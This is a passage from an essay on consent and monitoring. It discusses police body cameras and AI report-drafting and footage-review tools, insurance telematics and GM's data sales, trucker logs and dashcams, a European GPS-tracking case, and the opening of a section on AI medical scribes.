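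Unions can bargain over the terms, such as discipline for failing to record. In 2021, the Illinois labour board was considering a dispute over whether Chicago could give camera violations their own category in its disciplinary system. A collective agreement can be a fairer way to settle the terms than private conversations between each officer and a sergeant, because it reduces the imbalance of power. But it also binds officers who dislike it, so it doesn't show that any particular officer agreed.

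An officer's willingness to wear a camera may also matter less than one would expect. In *The Achilles Heel of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, Katz and colleagues (2022) found that Phoenix officers who volunteered for a camera activated it about as often as officers who were ordered to wear one.

### How officers use the switch

The same study covered more than 146,000 incidents in Phoenix between May 2017 and November 2018. At first, officers had to activate the camera on contact with a member of the public, and they did so in 40% of incidents. From early 2018 they had to activate it when they set out for a call, and the rate rose to 73%. By May 2022 it was about 90%, according to Katz in *Study shows policy is largest factor for police camera participation* (Hahne, 2022).

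Katz and colleagues concluded that department policy may be the most important influence on activation, but they warn against reading their findings as causal. Officers also had more practice by the time the new rule took effect, and activation can climb steeply while a programme is new. In Anaheim, California, average activation among 40 officers with cameras rose from 3% to 54% during the first six months of use in 2015. But in *An Officer-Level Examination*, Huff, White and colleagues (2024) followed 149 officers and found three patterns over time, all of which involved activation declining or tapering off.

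Average recording rates hide large differences between officers. In Anaheim, individual officers' six-month averages ranged from 0% to 72%, and Huff and colleagues found a range of 0% to 88% of calls. Officers' demographics, assignments and performance explained little of this variation. In Phoenix, rates differed by precinct, which suggests that officers partly copy their colleagues. A member of the public therefore can't predict from a department's policy alone whether an encounter will be recorded.

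COPA reviewed 96 misconduct investigations opened between January 2018 and August 2020, which included 186 allegations that officers had broken the camera rules. By the end of that period, it had upheld 68 of the allegations. In about half of those, the officer never turned the camera on. In nearly all the others, the officer turned it on late or off early, and in two the officer deliberately blocked the recording.

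The officers most often said that they had misunderstood the rule (19 cases) or had not realised that the camera was off (15). Only one admitted that the failure was intentional. People facing discipline have a reason to plead confusion, and COPA considered many of the excuses specious, partly because some officers had worn cameras for a year or two. Still, a rule to "record law-enforcement activity" leaves officers to decide when a chat on the pavement has become a stop. Phoenix's later rule is simpler to follow because officers generally know when they have set out for a call.

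These 68 cases come from complaints and mandatory investigations, so they don't show how often cameras fail in ordinary work. Chicago's data on street stops are a better measure. Of 290,145 stops in 2018 and 2019, 18% had no body-camera recording because nobody activated a camera or none was available. Those unrecorded stops led to more than 12,000 pat-downs without consent and 6,750 arrests.

Giving officers wide discretion over when to film leaves gaps where people most want a record. Phoenix officers activated their cameras in roughly 75% of violent and property incidents but only 60% of stops and other types of call. A burglary often leaves other evidence, such as a victim's account, a broken window and an emergency call, but when an officer initiates a stop, footage may be the only evidence besides the conflicting accounts of the officer and the person stopped. Almost half of the 68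 camera violations in Chicago arose in disputes about searches, seizures or false arrests.

Giving officers less discretion over when to record fills those gaps, but it also records more of everything else. Suppose two officers answer ten calls in a shift and drive eight minutes to each. A rule that starts the camera on departure adds 80 minutes of footage from inside their car, where they may discuss the call but also a divorce or a sergeant they dislike. Nobody needs most of this footage, but the department collects it so that it doesn't have to trust officers to press the button on arrival.

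### Private moments

Body camera rules exempt some situations from recording. Illinois law generally requires officers to turn the camera off when a victim or witness asks, and when they are dealing with a confidential informant. Departments commonly exempt officers' breaks, as well as medical settings unless an incident is under way there. In Chicago, a lunch break needs no exemption because the duty to record covers only law-enforcement activity.

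Most of these zones depend on the officer turning the camera off, even when they protect somebody else. A victim who doesn't want her kitchen on video has to know that she can object, and the officer has to act on her objection. The two Chicago officers who deliberately blocked their cameras were both dealing with domestic violence victims in incidents involving a fellow member of the department. COPA recommended discipline for both. Without a recording, an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer was protecting a victim's privacy or a colleague. Illinois law sensibly addresses this by having officers record the victim's request, where practical, before turning the camera off.

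The pre-event buffer saves video from before the officer activates the camera, so it can record people the rule is meant to protect. Suppose an officer leaves a hospital room at 2:00 and activates the camera at 2:01 for a fight in the corridor. A two-minute buffer saves everything from 1:59, including the last minute in the room, so the patient is filmed even though the officer obeyed the rule. Leaving out the sound protects what the patient said but still shows who was in the bed, and an informant may care more about their face than their words. The longer buffer that Chicago introduced captures more of how an incident began, but also more of anyone the officer has just left. To keep such places reliably unrecorded, the officer would have to take the camera out of buffering before entering and remember to put it back afterward.

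Automatic activation starts the camera when a sensor detects an event such as an officer drawing a weapon or switching on a patrol car's emergency lights. It would help with honest lapses. In 31 of the 68 Chicago cases, the officer's main explanation was forgetting, being distracted by danger or chaos, or not realising that the camera was off. It would help less in an ordinary street stop in which nobody draws a weapon or turns on a siren. COPA asked the department to consider a pilot, and the department replied that its vendor's automatic features cost too much.

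A sensor also can't detect that the person in front of the camera has asked not to be filmed. Some systems start the cameras of nearby officers too, so a camera could begin recording a victim's statement because another officer drew a weapon outside. A department that wants both automatic activation and meaningful exclusion zones therefore needs a second safeguard after recording, such as deleting the protected part or restricting who can open it.

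### Reports written from the audio

Body cameras originally gave officers evidence but didn't reduce their paperwork. AI may now do that. Fortune (2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant who would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing a report on a search. Software drafted it from his body-camera audio in eight seconds, and he thought the draft was better than anything he could have written.

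The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, the largest maker of body cameras. According to Axon, the audio uploads automatically when the officer stops recording, software transcribes it, and the officer can request a draft five minutes later. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes the remaining steps. The officer enters the type of incident, its severity and whether there was an arrest. A language model (GPT-4 in the version tested) then turns the transcript into a narrative. The draft contains blanks for the officer to fill in and can include deliberate errors to make sure somebody reads it. The officer edits the text and confirms under oath that it is accurate.

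The software works from a transcript, so it misses anything that isn't said aloud. Trainers in the study therefore taught officers to describe what they were seeing and doing, and to add spoken summaries. This gives officers an added reason to turn on the camera, since if they forget to turn it on they have to write the report themselves, and to say more while it's running, since that gives them a better draft.

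Adams and colleagues tested whether Draft One saves time in a randomised trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire. They drew 85 patrol officers from those willing to take part and gave the tool to 42 of them. They compared how long the two groups took from opening a report to submitting it, using 755 reports, and found no significant time saving.

The main estimate is too imprecise to show whether Draft One saved time. Reports took about 30 minutes less on average in the Draft One group than in the control group, where they averaged 111 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. The interval is this wide because a few reports took extremely long. The researchers had chosen the trial's size assuming a standard deviation of about 47 minutes, and the actual figure was more than ten times that.

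Their other analyses are more informative. With the longest 5% of reports removed, the control group averaged 47 minutes and the Draft One group took 2.9 minutes longer, with an interval from about 4 minutes saved to 10 minutes lost. A modest saving is still possible on those numbers, but not the 82% that Axon has advertised, which would be about 39 minutes. That figure came from officers' own estimates in Fort Collins, Colorado, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*

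One likely reason is that the narrative is only part of the job. Officers also enter details of every person they spoke to and every item they collected, and many already use templates for common offences. Another is that officers have to check the software's drafts. Techdirt reports that Manchester officers spent a good deal of time removing irrelevant material, correcting mistakes and adding facts the software had missed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial for a similar reason.

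Adams told KQED that the Manchester result concerned "one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". The software is also old, and current models write much better than GPT-4 did. Better drafts should need fewer corrections, but officers will still have to log the evidence and read any report they must swear to. Independent evidence from elsewhere is thin. In a summary of it quoted by the ACLU, a US civil-liberties organisation, Adams says that a different tool in England added 18.5 minutes per incident, while AI scribes for doctors saved a modest amount of time.

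Adams et al. later tested whether AI improves the quality of reports. They gave 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 senior officers with long experience of approving reports. The reviewers could not tell which reports involved AI, and they approved about 22% of both kinds. Their ratings showed no overall difference in quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). Accuracy was one of six dimensions, so this could be a chance finding. The reviewers also rated the AI-assisted reports less complete on information that a transcript can't contain, and it is troubling that they still approved them as often as the others.

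Most officers in Manchester believed that Draft One made them faster, according to Techdirt, although the timestamps did not show it. Editing a draft may be less tiring than starting from a blank page, which the trial can't rule out because it measured only time. But an officer who accepts more recording to save half an hour per report, and saves no time, has agreed because of a mistaken belief about the benefit. A department could easily correct that belief by showing officers their own times with and without the software.

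The Oklahoma City sergeant's draft also mentioned the colour of the suspects' car, which he did not remember hearing a colleague say. This might help an investigation, but a report in his name could then include details he knew only from the software, and a defence lawyer may want to know which ones.

### Disclosure and first drafts

California's *Penal Code section 13663* is designed to make that possible. Since January 2026, agencies must have a policy requiring each AI-assisted report to name the program and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign the report to verify its facts. The agency must also keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage the software drew on. Utah's law, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires a disclaimer and the author's certification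 but doesn't require agencies to keep the first draft.

The original AI draft matters because a disclaimer can't show which sentences the software wrote. In July 2025, EFF reported that Draft One deleted its draft once the officer closed the window, and quoted a statement that this was "by design". The contents page of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists a retention report for original AI drafts, so agencies can apparently keep them.

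A stored AI draft of a police report adds to the records kept on an officer, since comparing it with the final report shows every sentence the officer deleted. California limits the risk by providing that the draft does not count as the officer's statement. A lawyer can't treat the software's mistake as the officer's earlier account, although they may still question the edits.

The law gives less protection to other people on the recording. It bars vendors from selling the material or sharing it for their own purposes, but lets them access processed data for "accuracy improvement, or system refinement". A victim who described an assault to the police may not expect a software company to use that account to improve its product.

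The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, refuses AI-assisted police reports, according to the R Street Institute. Police in several New Jersey towns already use AI to draft theirs, News From The States reports in *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026). In June 2026, the San Diego Police Department told officers in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use and Prohibitions* (2026) that it did not authorise generative AI for reports, and warned that uploading case information could expose victims and witnesses. But by October the department was considering buying report-writing software, according to McWhinney's *Head of Cop Union Opposes AI-Police Reports* (2026).

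San Diego's police chief, Scott Wahl, said AI could speed up reports, but the officers' union wanted money for staffing first (Aarons, 2026, *San Diego Police Department explores AI for report writing and training*). The union's head, Jared Wilson, opposed the idea, at least for now (Voice of San Diego, 2026, *Cop Union Prez Not in Favor of AI Police Reports*).

Staffing affects how much relief officers would get. The amount of paperwork per officer depends partly on how many officers share it, and the city decides that. If the software did save time, an understaffed department would probably use it to answer more calls, which Adams and colleagues describe as one of the hoped-for benefits. The public might gain a good deal, but the officers would finish their shifts no less tired and with more of their work on record.

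### AI review of the archive

Report-drafting software processes one incident at a time, at an officer's request, but other software reviews all of a department's footage and scores officers' behavior, which is AI oversight of a team. One such product, Truleo, flags language such as insults, threats and profanity. Supervisors can also use it to clip a good interaction and send the officer a compliment, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024).

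The case for using AI to review body camera footage starts with how little of it people watch. Dallas police record an estimated 200,000 videos a month, according to the NIJ, the US Justice Department's research agency. Cameras can do little to restrain officers who know nobody will watch the footage. Software could also assess officers' ordinary work, which supervisors now judge from personal impressions and occasional complaints.

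Suppose an officer makes 100 recordings a month and insults somebody in one of them. A lieutenant who watches two at random has a 2% chance of finding the insult that month, and about a 22% chance of finding at least one in a year. Software that reliably recognised insults would find all twelve that year. But if it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless recordings, it would also report about twelve insults that never happened, so about half of the flagged recordings would be false alarms. Staff are therefore right to fear that software will miss the context, unless a person watches each flagged clip before anything happens to the officer.

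Randomised trials suggest that AI reviews of body-camera footage can change officers' behaviour. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports results from two large agencies. In the one under a court-supervised reform agreement, substandard professionalism fell significantly. In the other, which had no outside oversight, highly professional interactions became more common. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports a six-month trial in two Arizona departments, where the gain in professionalism was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in one department, but the combined result depended on the statistical method.

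In the Arizona trial, Truleo itself generated the professionalism ratings, so an officer could raise them by learning which phrases score well. Use of force is a better measure because officers can't reduce it just by changing their wording. The ratings still have some value, since people are better off hearing fewer insults from the police, even if officers are only trying to raise their scores.

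Few police agencies use AI to review body camera footage. In Henry and colleagues' survey, 13.6% of agencies with cameras had explored it and 20 agencies, or 3%, had adopted it. According to The Denver Post, Aurora, Colorado, let its $250,000 contract with Truleo lapse, and months later researchers reported that incidents of profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language had dropped by 57% among 220 officers while the system was in use.

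A union has stronger grounds to object to scoring officers' conversations than to a drafting tool. Officers who accepted cameras as evidence for disputed incidents did not agree to have every conversation scored, so scoring is a secondary use of the footage. It also doesn't obviously reduce their workload. A department could make scoring more acceptable by agreeing with the union to use the scores only for coaching, let officers challenge them, and exclude footage recorded before the agreement. It would be harder to promise that the scores won't affect promotion decisions once managers have seen them.

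Members of the public who are filmed have no union to negotiate for them. Spokane County, Washington, has received almost $1 million in federal money for a system that makes footage searchable, R Street Institute reports. A supervisor could find an arrest by typing "step out of the vehicle". The system can also automatically redact footage before release, a job that takes Spokane's police about 11 minutes of staff time per minute of video. Redaction protects the people in a video from outsiders, but they become easier to find for anyone with access to the archive. Until now, their privacy has often depended mainly on nobody having time to watch the footage.

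## Tracking drivers: insurance discounts, trucks and vans

A police department can order its officers to wear cameras, but a car insurer usually has to pay customers to let it monitor their driving. Because monitored-driving insurance affects people's actual bills, it shows what they accept in return for monitoring more clearly than the small inducements offered to shoppers and students did.

### How a monitored discount works

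Telematics is the usual name for devices that report a vehicle's location, motion and driver behaviour. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied the first major telematics programme in US car insurance. New customers decided whether to join just before they saw the insurer's prices. Those who joined received a small device by post and kept it plugged into the car for about 100 to 150 days. It tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, and could beep when the driver did something that counted against them. The insurer then reduced the record to a single score.

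Customers who joined got an average of 4.6% off their first six-month premium, regardless of how they drove. Their driving score then set the discount on every later premium, which averaged about 7%, though a bad score could bring a surcharge.

This programme passes most of the tests of meaningful consent. People who refused paid the same base price as people who joined, and the insurer did not raise prices when it introduced monitoring, so it behaved like Firm A. Customers could drop out without penalty for two months, during which the insurer told them their projected discount. Anyone who quit later got the maximum surcharge. Of those who started, 27% did not finish, and nearly all of them left during the penalty-free period. The privacy policy barred the insurer from sharing identifiable data, and the insurer did not use the data to handle accident claims. The programme does worst on information,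 because customers knew which habits counted but not how the insurer converted them into a discount.

The insurer had commercial reasons to treat drivers well if they refused monitoring. Jin and Vasserman calculated that it could not profit from a large surcharge on unmonitored drivers, because too many would switch to a rival. Some state regulators also disliked any price increase. Penalizing refusal, as Firm B did, works much better on people who can't easily leave.

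Insurers now often collect the data through a phone app or directly from the car. According to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, drivers their insurer considers safe might save up to 30 or 40%, while those it considers risky may save nothing.

### What monitoring costs the driver

Jin and Vasserman had records on more than a million customers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. Only about 10–20% of new customers completed the monitoring. These customers were already safer than average, and they drove even more safely while the device was in the car. To measure that improvement, the researchers compared their claims during and after monitoring, then subtracted the change in unmonitored customers' claims over the same months. By this measure, drivers were about 30% safer during a fully monitored six months.

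Better driving during monitoring accounted for 64% of the difference in claims between the two groups, and the rest came from differences in who joined. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, found a similar response in another insurance programme, where hard braking fell by 21% after six months but mileage did not change significantly. Most drivers still have to get to work, but they can brake more gently without giving anything up.

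Many more customers would have joined the programme if money were all that mattered to them. Jin and Vasserman used a statistical model to estimate the hidden cost that would explain why they didn't. It was $93 for the average driver, and between $80 and $105 for half of drivers. This figure includes concern about privacy, but also the effort of careful driving, the bother of installing the device, and any mistaken beliefs about the programme.

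Liability cover, which pays for harm to others, cost an average of $380 per six months. The first discount was therefore worth about $17, and each renewal discount about $27. The savings would be larger if the same percentages applied to the average total premium of $632.

| Total saved by the end of | On a $380 premium | On a $632 premium |
|---|---|---|
| The first six months | $17 | $29 |
| One renewal (1 year) | $44 | $73 |
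| Two renewals (18 months) | $71 | $118 |
| Three renewals (2 years) | $97 | $162 |

On the smaller premium, an average driver with an average discount is $49 short after a year of the $93 needed to make up for being monitored, and breaks even only during the third renewal. Breaking even within a year would take a renewal discount of about 20%. A driver who needs only $40 to make up for being monitored comes out ahead within the year. The driver must also stay with the insurer, because rivals can't see the score and won't honour it. Between 5% and 20% of customers left after each six-month period.

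Most people who turned the offer down may therefore have been right to, and they needn't have been confused or unusually concerned about privacy. Refusal is still common. In October 2025, *Despite Potential Savings, Many Drivers Are Too Worried About Data Privacy*, from a website that earns commission from insurers, reported that 88% of US drivers had not enrolled in such a programme.

Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring produced a yearly gain of $11.60 for the customer and $7.90 for the insurer, and a loss of $6.20 for rival insurers, averaged over all customers, including those who refused it. Most of the net gain came from safer driving. Some of that benefit goes to people who never agreed to monitoring, because a liability claim usually means that the driver has hurt someone else or damaged their property.

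Some insurers offer to collect speed and time instead of satellite positions, and present this as more private. *Elastic Pathing: Your Speed is Enough to Track You* (2014) disputes that. Suppose a car leaves a known home address, slows for a corner after 300 metres and stops for a minute 800 metres later. Only a few routes on the map fit, and each further stop rules out more of them. The insurer may therefore still be able to work out where the driver went.

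### General Motors and the sale of driving data

General Motors (GM) presented its Smart Driver feature to customers as a way to improve their driving, and enrolled millions of people in it between 2016 and 2024. State attorneys general accused GM of breaking a promise not to sell drivers' data without permission. According to Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026), they said that GM sold behaviour and location data to brokers, who resold it to insurers, and that insurers used it to set and sometimes raise premiums. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that the enrolment process was misleading.

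GM argues that its user terms allowed the sharing, according to The Dispute Index's *GM says its terms allowed driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (2026). Even if they did, that doesn't meet the test of specific consent, because someone who wants tips on braking hasn't agreed to let an insurer use the same data to price their policy. Smart Driver also didn't spare drivers any chore, so they got little in return for their data.

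The secrecy also removed the main public benefit of monitoring. Drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study drove more safely because they knew the insurer was collecting data and would reward good driving. A driver who doesn't know an insurer will see the record has no such reason to slow down.

In October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle with 35 states and the District of Columbia. It must also limit the driving data it collects and get drivers' express consent before collecting or sharing it. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports the states' claim that GM sold the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers. The settlement comes to about $21 for each of them. GM had already agreed in May to pay California $12.75 million. A nationwide private class action was still unresolved in early November.

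According to Fortune (2025), the FTC's settlement bars GM for 20 years from selling customers' driving data without their knowledge and explicit consent, and for five years from disclosing the data to consumer reporting agencies even if customers consent. The five-year ban takes a choice away from drivers who might want insurers to see a good record. It makes sense if the FTC doubts that GM can currently obtain meaningful consent.

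### Electronic logs in trucks

People who drive for a living are less able to refuse tracking. A US trucker may normally drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work, and must then take ten hours off. Drivers used to record their hours by hand on a paper grid. Since December 2017, a federal rule has required most long-haul trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically.

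The device relieves drivers of keeping a paper log, but they can no longer misstate their hours to reach a safe parking place or make up for a delay. Suppose a driver starts work and a warehouse keeps the truck waiting for five hours. Nine hours of the 14 remain, so the driver loses two of the 11 driving hours. At 55 miles an hour and 60 cents a mile, that is $66 of pay. With a paper log, the driver might have recorded the wait as rest and kept going. That would be illegal and possibly dangerous, but the driver didn't cause the delay.

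Carriers commonly pay truckers by the mile and pay little or nothing for waiting, so drivers have a reason to work when tired. In *Data Driven* (2022), Karen Levy, a sociologist who spent years interviewing truckers, argues that electronic logs enforce the limit on hours without removing that incentive. Carriers also combined the compulsory log, which was meant to protect drivers from overwork, with their own fleet-management systems, which can record fuel use, braking and location. Dispatchers who once had to ask drivers how they were getting on could now see that a driver had two legal hours left and press the driver to work them.

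The law requires the logs, so no driver consented to them in any meaningful sense. The industry still hasn't settled whether they were worth it. The American Transportation Research Institute's *Highlighted Research* page announces a new project to assess the costs and benefits of the hours rules and the logging mandate.

### How a dashcam detects distraction

Older video systems saved a clip when an accelerometer sensed sudden braking or swerving. A person then watched the clip to decide whether anything dangerous had happened and what the driver had been doing. *Fleet-based Driver Monitoring Systems* (Camden, Glenn and colleagues, 2022) explains that newer systems use AI to analyse the footage as the truck moves. One camera films the road and another films the driver.

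To detect distraction, the software typically finds the driver's face in each frame and estimates where the head and eyes are pointing. If they point away from the road for longer than a set time while the truck is moving, the software sounds an alarm and may save a clip for the carrier. It can detect fatigue in the same way, from closed eyelids. At 65 miles an hour a truck covers about 190 feet in two seconds, so an immediate alarm can help prevent a crash, while a manager watching the clip a week later is too late to intervene.

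The length of a glance is weak evidence of its purpose. A driver who takes a long look to the side could be looking at a phone or checking a mirror before changing lanes. Some drivers complained to Camden and colleagues that the cameras don't account for the situation on the road. Schlund and Zitek proposed this same fear of being misread as an explanation for hostility to AI monitors.

### The evidence on safety

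Camden and colleagues report that truck and delivery drivers in the US died at work at 7.7 times the average rate for all workers in 2019. A camera that prevented crashes could therefore greatly benefit the drivers it films. They review studies in which video monitoring combined with coaching reduced risky driving. One trial with more than 300 commercial drivers found fewer crashes, near-crashes and similar conflicts, but the result depended on how the carrier used the data, with regular coaching within a week of the incident working best.

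Larger estimates are less reliable. In one study of nine carriers, eight had combined video with coaching and other safety improvements and had cut crashes by 32% to 66%. But the study was designed to describe carriers that had greatly reduced their crashes, so it can't show how many others bought cameras and saw no change. It also can't separate the effect of the camera from that of the coaching. Another estimate, that video and coaching on every large truck and bus could save 801 lives a year, extrapolates from two carriers to the whole country. A later estimate for cameras in commercial vehicles was 112 to 293 lives. Even the lowest figure would be a good reason to fit cameras if it is right.

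Amazon reported that crashes fell by 48% and distracted driving by 45% in its pilot of cameras in delivery vans. A company that pilots cameras after a bad year will usually see some improvement anyway, because more ordinary years tend to follow bad ones. A comparison with similar vans without cameras would help separate the effect of the cameras from this expected improvement. The American Transportation Research Institute's *Driver-Facing Camera Data Collection Form* (2026) collects a year of safety data from before carriers installed cameras and a year from after, and the institute plans a separate survey of carriers without them.

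On present evidence, cameras probably prevent some crashes when someone uses the footage to coach drivers promptly and competently. It is less clear how much of the benefit requires filming the driver's face. Camden and colleagues rightly argue that a road-facing camera misses what the driver did, but it would still show a coach that a driver follows too closely.

### What truckers think of the cameras

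The American Transportation Research Institute's *ATRI Research* release summarises a 2023 study in which the 650 surveyed truckers who already had driver-facing cameras gave them an average approval of 2.24 on a scale from 0 to 10. Drivers with road-facing cameras gave those 8.19, according to Transport Topics' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers* (2023). Truckers therefore seem to object strongly to being filmed themselves but have little objection to video in general.

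The usual argument for filming drivers is that the footage can prove their innocence. Legal and insurance experts told the institute that driver-facing footage, when available, exonerates the driver in 52% of insurance claims and 49% of lawsuits. But the lawyers also thought that it showed negligence in 39% of lawsuits, while road-facing footage exonerated the driver in 63% and showed negligence in 36%, as the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reports. These are estimates from experience, not counts of cases, and footage from the two cameras may be used in different kinds of case. Still, the road-facing camera, which drivers already like, gives them most of the protection they want from false accusations.

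One driver in the survey imagined a car running a red light and hitting the truck. The road-facing camera would prove that the truck had a green light, but the driver-facing camera would show the trucker taking a drink at the moment of impact, which the other side's lawyer could use. Wendt (2023), in *Research*, found that drivers who had been through a lawsuit involving such footage still had a higher opinion of the cameras than other drivers did.

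Approval was 87% higher where carriers used the footage for coaching, training and improving their safety programmes than where they used it for none of these. But even if the lower group had scored the overall average of 2.24, an 87% increase would take it only to about 4.2. As in Schlund and Zitek's telephone-sales experiment, a helpful purpose reduced opposition to monitoring but did not make it popular.

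Drivers also cared who could watch the footage. Wendt reports that 64% thought safety directors should be able to see it and 47% thought the driver should have full access, while executives and dispatchers were the least welcome viewers. Women rated the protection of their privacy 34% lower than men did, and some described voyeurism and sexual harassment by the employees who reviewed the footage. Limiting access to safety staff would not protect these women if safety staff are the ones misusing the footage. Letting drivers see who has opened each clip would help more, and so would having an outside firm review the footage, which drivers suggested to Camden and colleagues.

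Only 7.3% of the suggestions for improving acceptance were for more pay. More drivers wanted carriers to view footage only after a crash (18.8%), or wanted the camera off when the truck wasn't moving (16.7%). Jin and Vasserman could estimate how much money it takes to get drivers to accept a plug-in device that scores their braking for a few months. Money may be less effective at getting truckers to accept a camera pointed at their faces for years, or truckers may doubt that anyone would offer enough.

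*Industry Use and Perspectives on Driver-Facing Cameras* (Leslie, 2024) reports that new entrants to trucking approved of the cameras more than others did, and that approval rises with use. Experience may have reassured drivers, but those who hated the cameras most may also have left or avoided carriers that use them. New entrants, like later recruits to Firm B, may never have known the job without them.

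Few drivers seem to leave over cameras. Camden and colleagues cite an industry poll in which 90% said they would not take a job with a carrier that used driver-facing cameras, but they also cite a carrier where three of 150 drivers quit after it installed them. Carriers without cameras may also be getting scarcer. Trucking Dive reports that the institute advises these carriers to prepare a thorough justification in case they are sued. Such advice pushes carriers to install cameras whatever their drivers want.

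### Amazon's form and the UPS contract

In 2021, Amazon required delivery drivers in the US to sign a consent form covering cameras in their vans and biometric information, such as a photograph to confirm the driver's identity. Most of these drivers worked for contractors, not for Amazon. Drivers who refused to sign could no longer deliver Amazon's packages.

Drivers who refused would have lost their jobs, so a signature shows little more than that the driver received notice. The drivers also had little to gain in return. Camden and colleagues report that some drivers said the cameras slowed them down, because they had often sped, skipped the seatbelt or rolled through stop signs to finish their routes on time. If a route takes nine hours to drive legally and the schedule allows eight, the camera will record the driver's shortcut but not the planning error that led to it. A fair bargain would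 have included adjusting the routes when the cameras were installed.

The Teamsters, the union representing UPS drivers, negotiated limits on driver-facing cameras in the five-year contract that UPS workers ratified in 2023. UPS can't drop those limits on its own when it buys new software. Bargaining also let members trade the issue against pay and hours, which a driver can't do when signing a consent form.

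As in the police, a union's agreement binds even members who would have chosen differently, and the limits it sets last only as long as the contract. Most truckers have no such contract. Wendt reports that some told the American Transportation Research Institute they would settle for a legally binding agreement with their carrier, or an outside auditor to check that the carrier followed its own rules. Three of the truckers in Camden and colleagues' groups suggested that a board with driver members review discipline based on footage.

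### Off duty

A long-haul trucker may sleep, eat and call home a few feet from the camera. One driver compared the cab to a house and said that owning the truck did not entitle the company to point a camera at the person living in it. Wendt reports rare cases in which cameras switched on at random or safety managers discussed footage of off-duty drivers.

Carriers often promise that the camera records only when something happens, such as hard braking. Camden and colleagues call constant recording a misconception and explain that the system saves and uploads video only after a trigger. But one of the 24 drivers they interviewed had heard the same thing from an employer, then walked into the boss's office and found that the camera was recording on a 30-day loop. Both accounts can be accurate, because a dashcam may film continuously and send only some clips to the office. If the device keeps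 the rest for a month, that footage stays private only if nobody asks for it during that time.

Recording sound can be worse than recording video. Another driver's employer said the camera recorded only video, then fired a co-worker who had insulted the manager while driving. The driver suspected that the camera had picked up the insult. Nobody established that it had, but colleagues who believe it did will be careful about what they say in the cab.

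Drivers most like remedies they can check for themselves. Eight of the 13 truckers in the interviews wanted a red or green light to show when the camera was recording. Many drivers in the institute's survey wanted a shutter they could close by hand, since it blocks the lens whether or not the company has told the truth about its software. But a tired driver can forget to close the shutter at night or open it in the morning. Lawyers also warn that switching cameras off leaves the carrier more vulnerable in court.

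Leslie recommends that carriers turn the driver-facing camera off whenever the truck is in park. This rule covers sleep and most meals, but the camera stays on when an off-duty driver takes the truck to a restaurant. Four truckers had a better idea, connecting the camera to the electronic log. The log already records whether the driver is on duty, so the camera could turn off when the driver goes off duty.

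Electronic logs have a personal-use mode for trips such as a drive to a restaurant. While it is on, the log records the truck's position only to within about ten miles. The mode doesn't affect any separate tracker the carrier uses, which can still record the restaurant's exact address. A driver who turns the mode on may reasonably think the trip is private even if the tracker is recording it.

The same problem reached the European Court of Human Rights in *Florindo de Almeida Vasconcelos Gramaxo v. Portugal* (2022), the court's first ruling on location tracking at work. Gramaxo visited doctors for a pharmaceutical company. LawInside's *Un licenciement fondé sur les données GPS conforme à la CEDH ?* explains that he could use the company car privately, but had to declare and pay for those kilometres. The company installed GPS receivers in its cars and told staff what they were for. The receivers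 worked 24 hours a day, including at weekends. The company found that Gramaxo had declared false distances, and dismissed him.

The court held, by four votes to three, that Portugal had not violated his right to private life. He had known about the receiver, and the Portuguese appeal court had relied only on the distances, leaving aside the data on when and where he worked. In effect, the judges protected his free time by letting the company collect everything but lawfully use only a small part of it against him.

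He got that protection only by going to court, years after the recording. De Lancastre Valente and Azevedo Mendes (2017) describe a dispute with very similar facts, in which the employer's online platform showed the start, end, duration and distance of every journey. A manager who looked up the distance of a Saturday trip on such a platform could also see where the employee had spent that day.

The company could have checked the distances while collecting less data. The receiver could have had a button for private trips that made it log only the distance. An honest driver would press it every Saturday, and the company would see only the distance the driver had to pay for. If a driver left it off to pass a private trip off as work, the company would see the whole route.

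The judgment doesn't give employers general permission to monitor staff by GPS. act legal's *GPS in Company Vehicles* describes a case in which the Lisbon Court of Appeal upheld a penalty against a company that, after customers complained, had compared a saleswoman's daily reports with her car's GPS history. The court considered this unlawful remote surveillance. Her employer had used the routes to check her work, whereas the courts let Gramaxo's employer rely only on how far he had driven.

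## AI scribes in the consulting room

An AI scribe records a medical visit and drafts the clinician's note. The clinician gets most of the convenience, but many of the recorded words are the patient's. Drivers who accept a tracker, by contrast, usually get the benefits themselves, such as a discount or evidence after a crash.

### From the microphone to the note

A clinician typically starts the scribe from a phone app at the beginning of a visit. Speech-recognition software transcribes the conversation, and a language model condenses the transcript into a clinical note. Note Buddy, a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built for itself, labels the speaker and language of every word, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. A patient can therefore switch between English and Mandarin, and the model still produces a single note.

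The clinician then corrects the draft and signs it. The signed note goes into the medical record, while the audio and transcript may stay on a company's servers for weeks or months before deletion.

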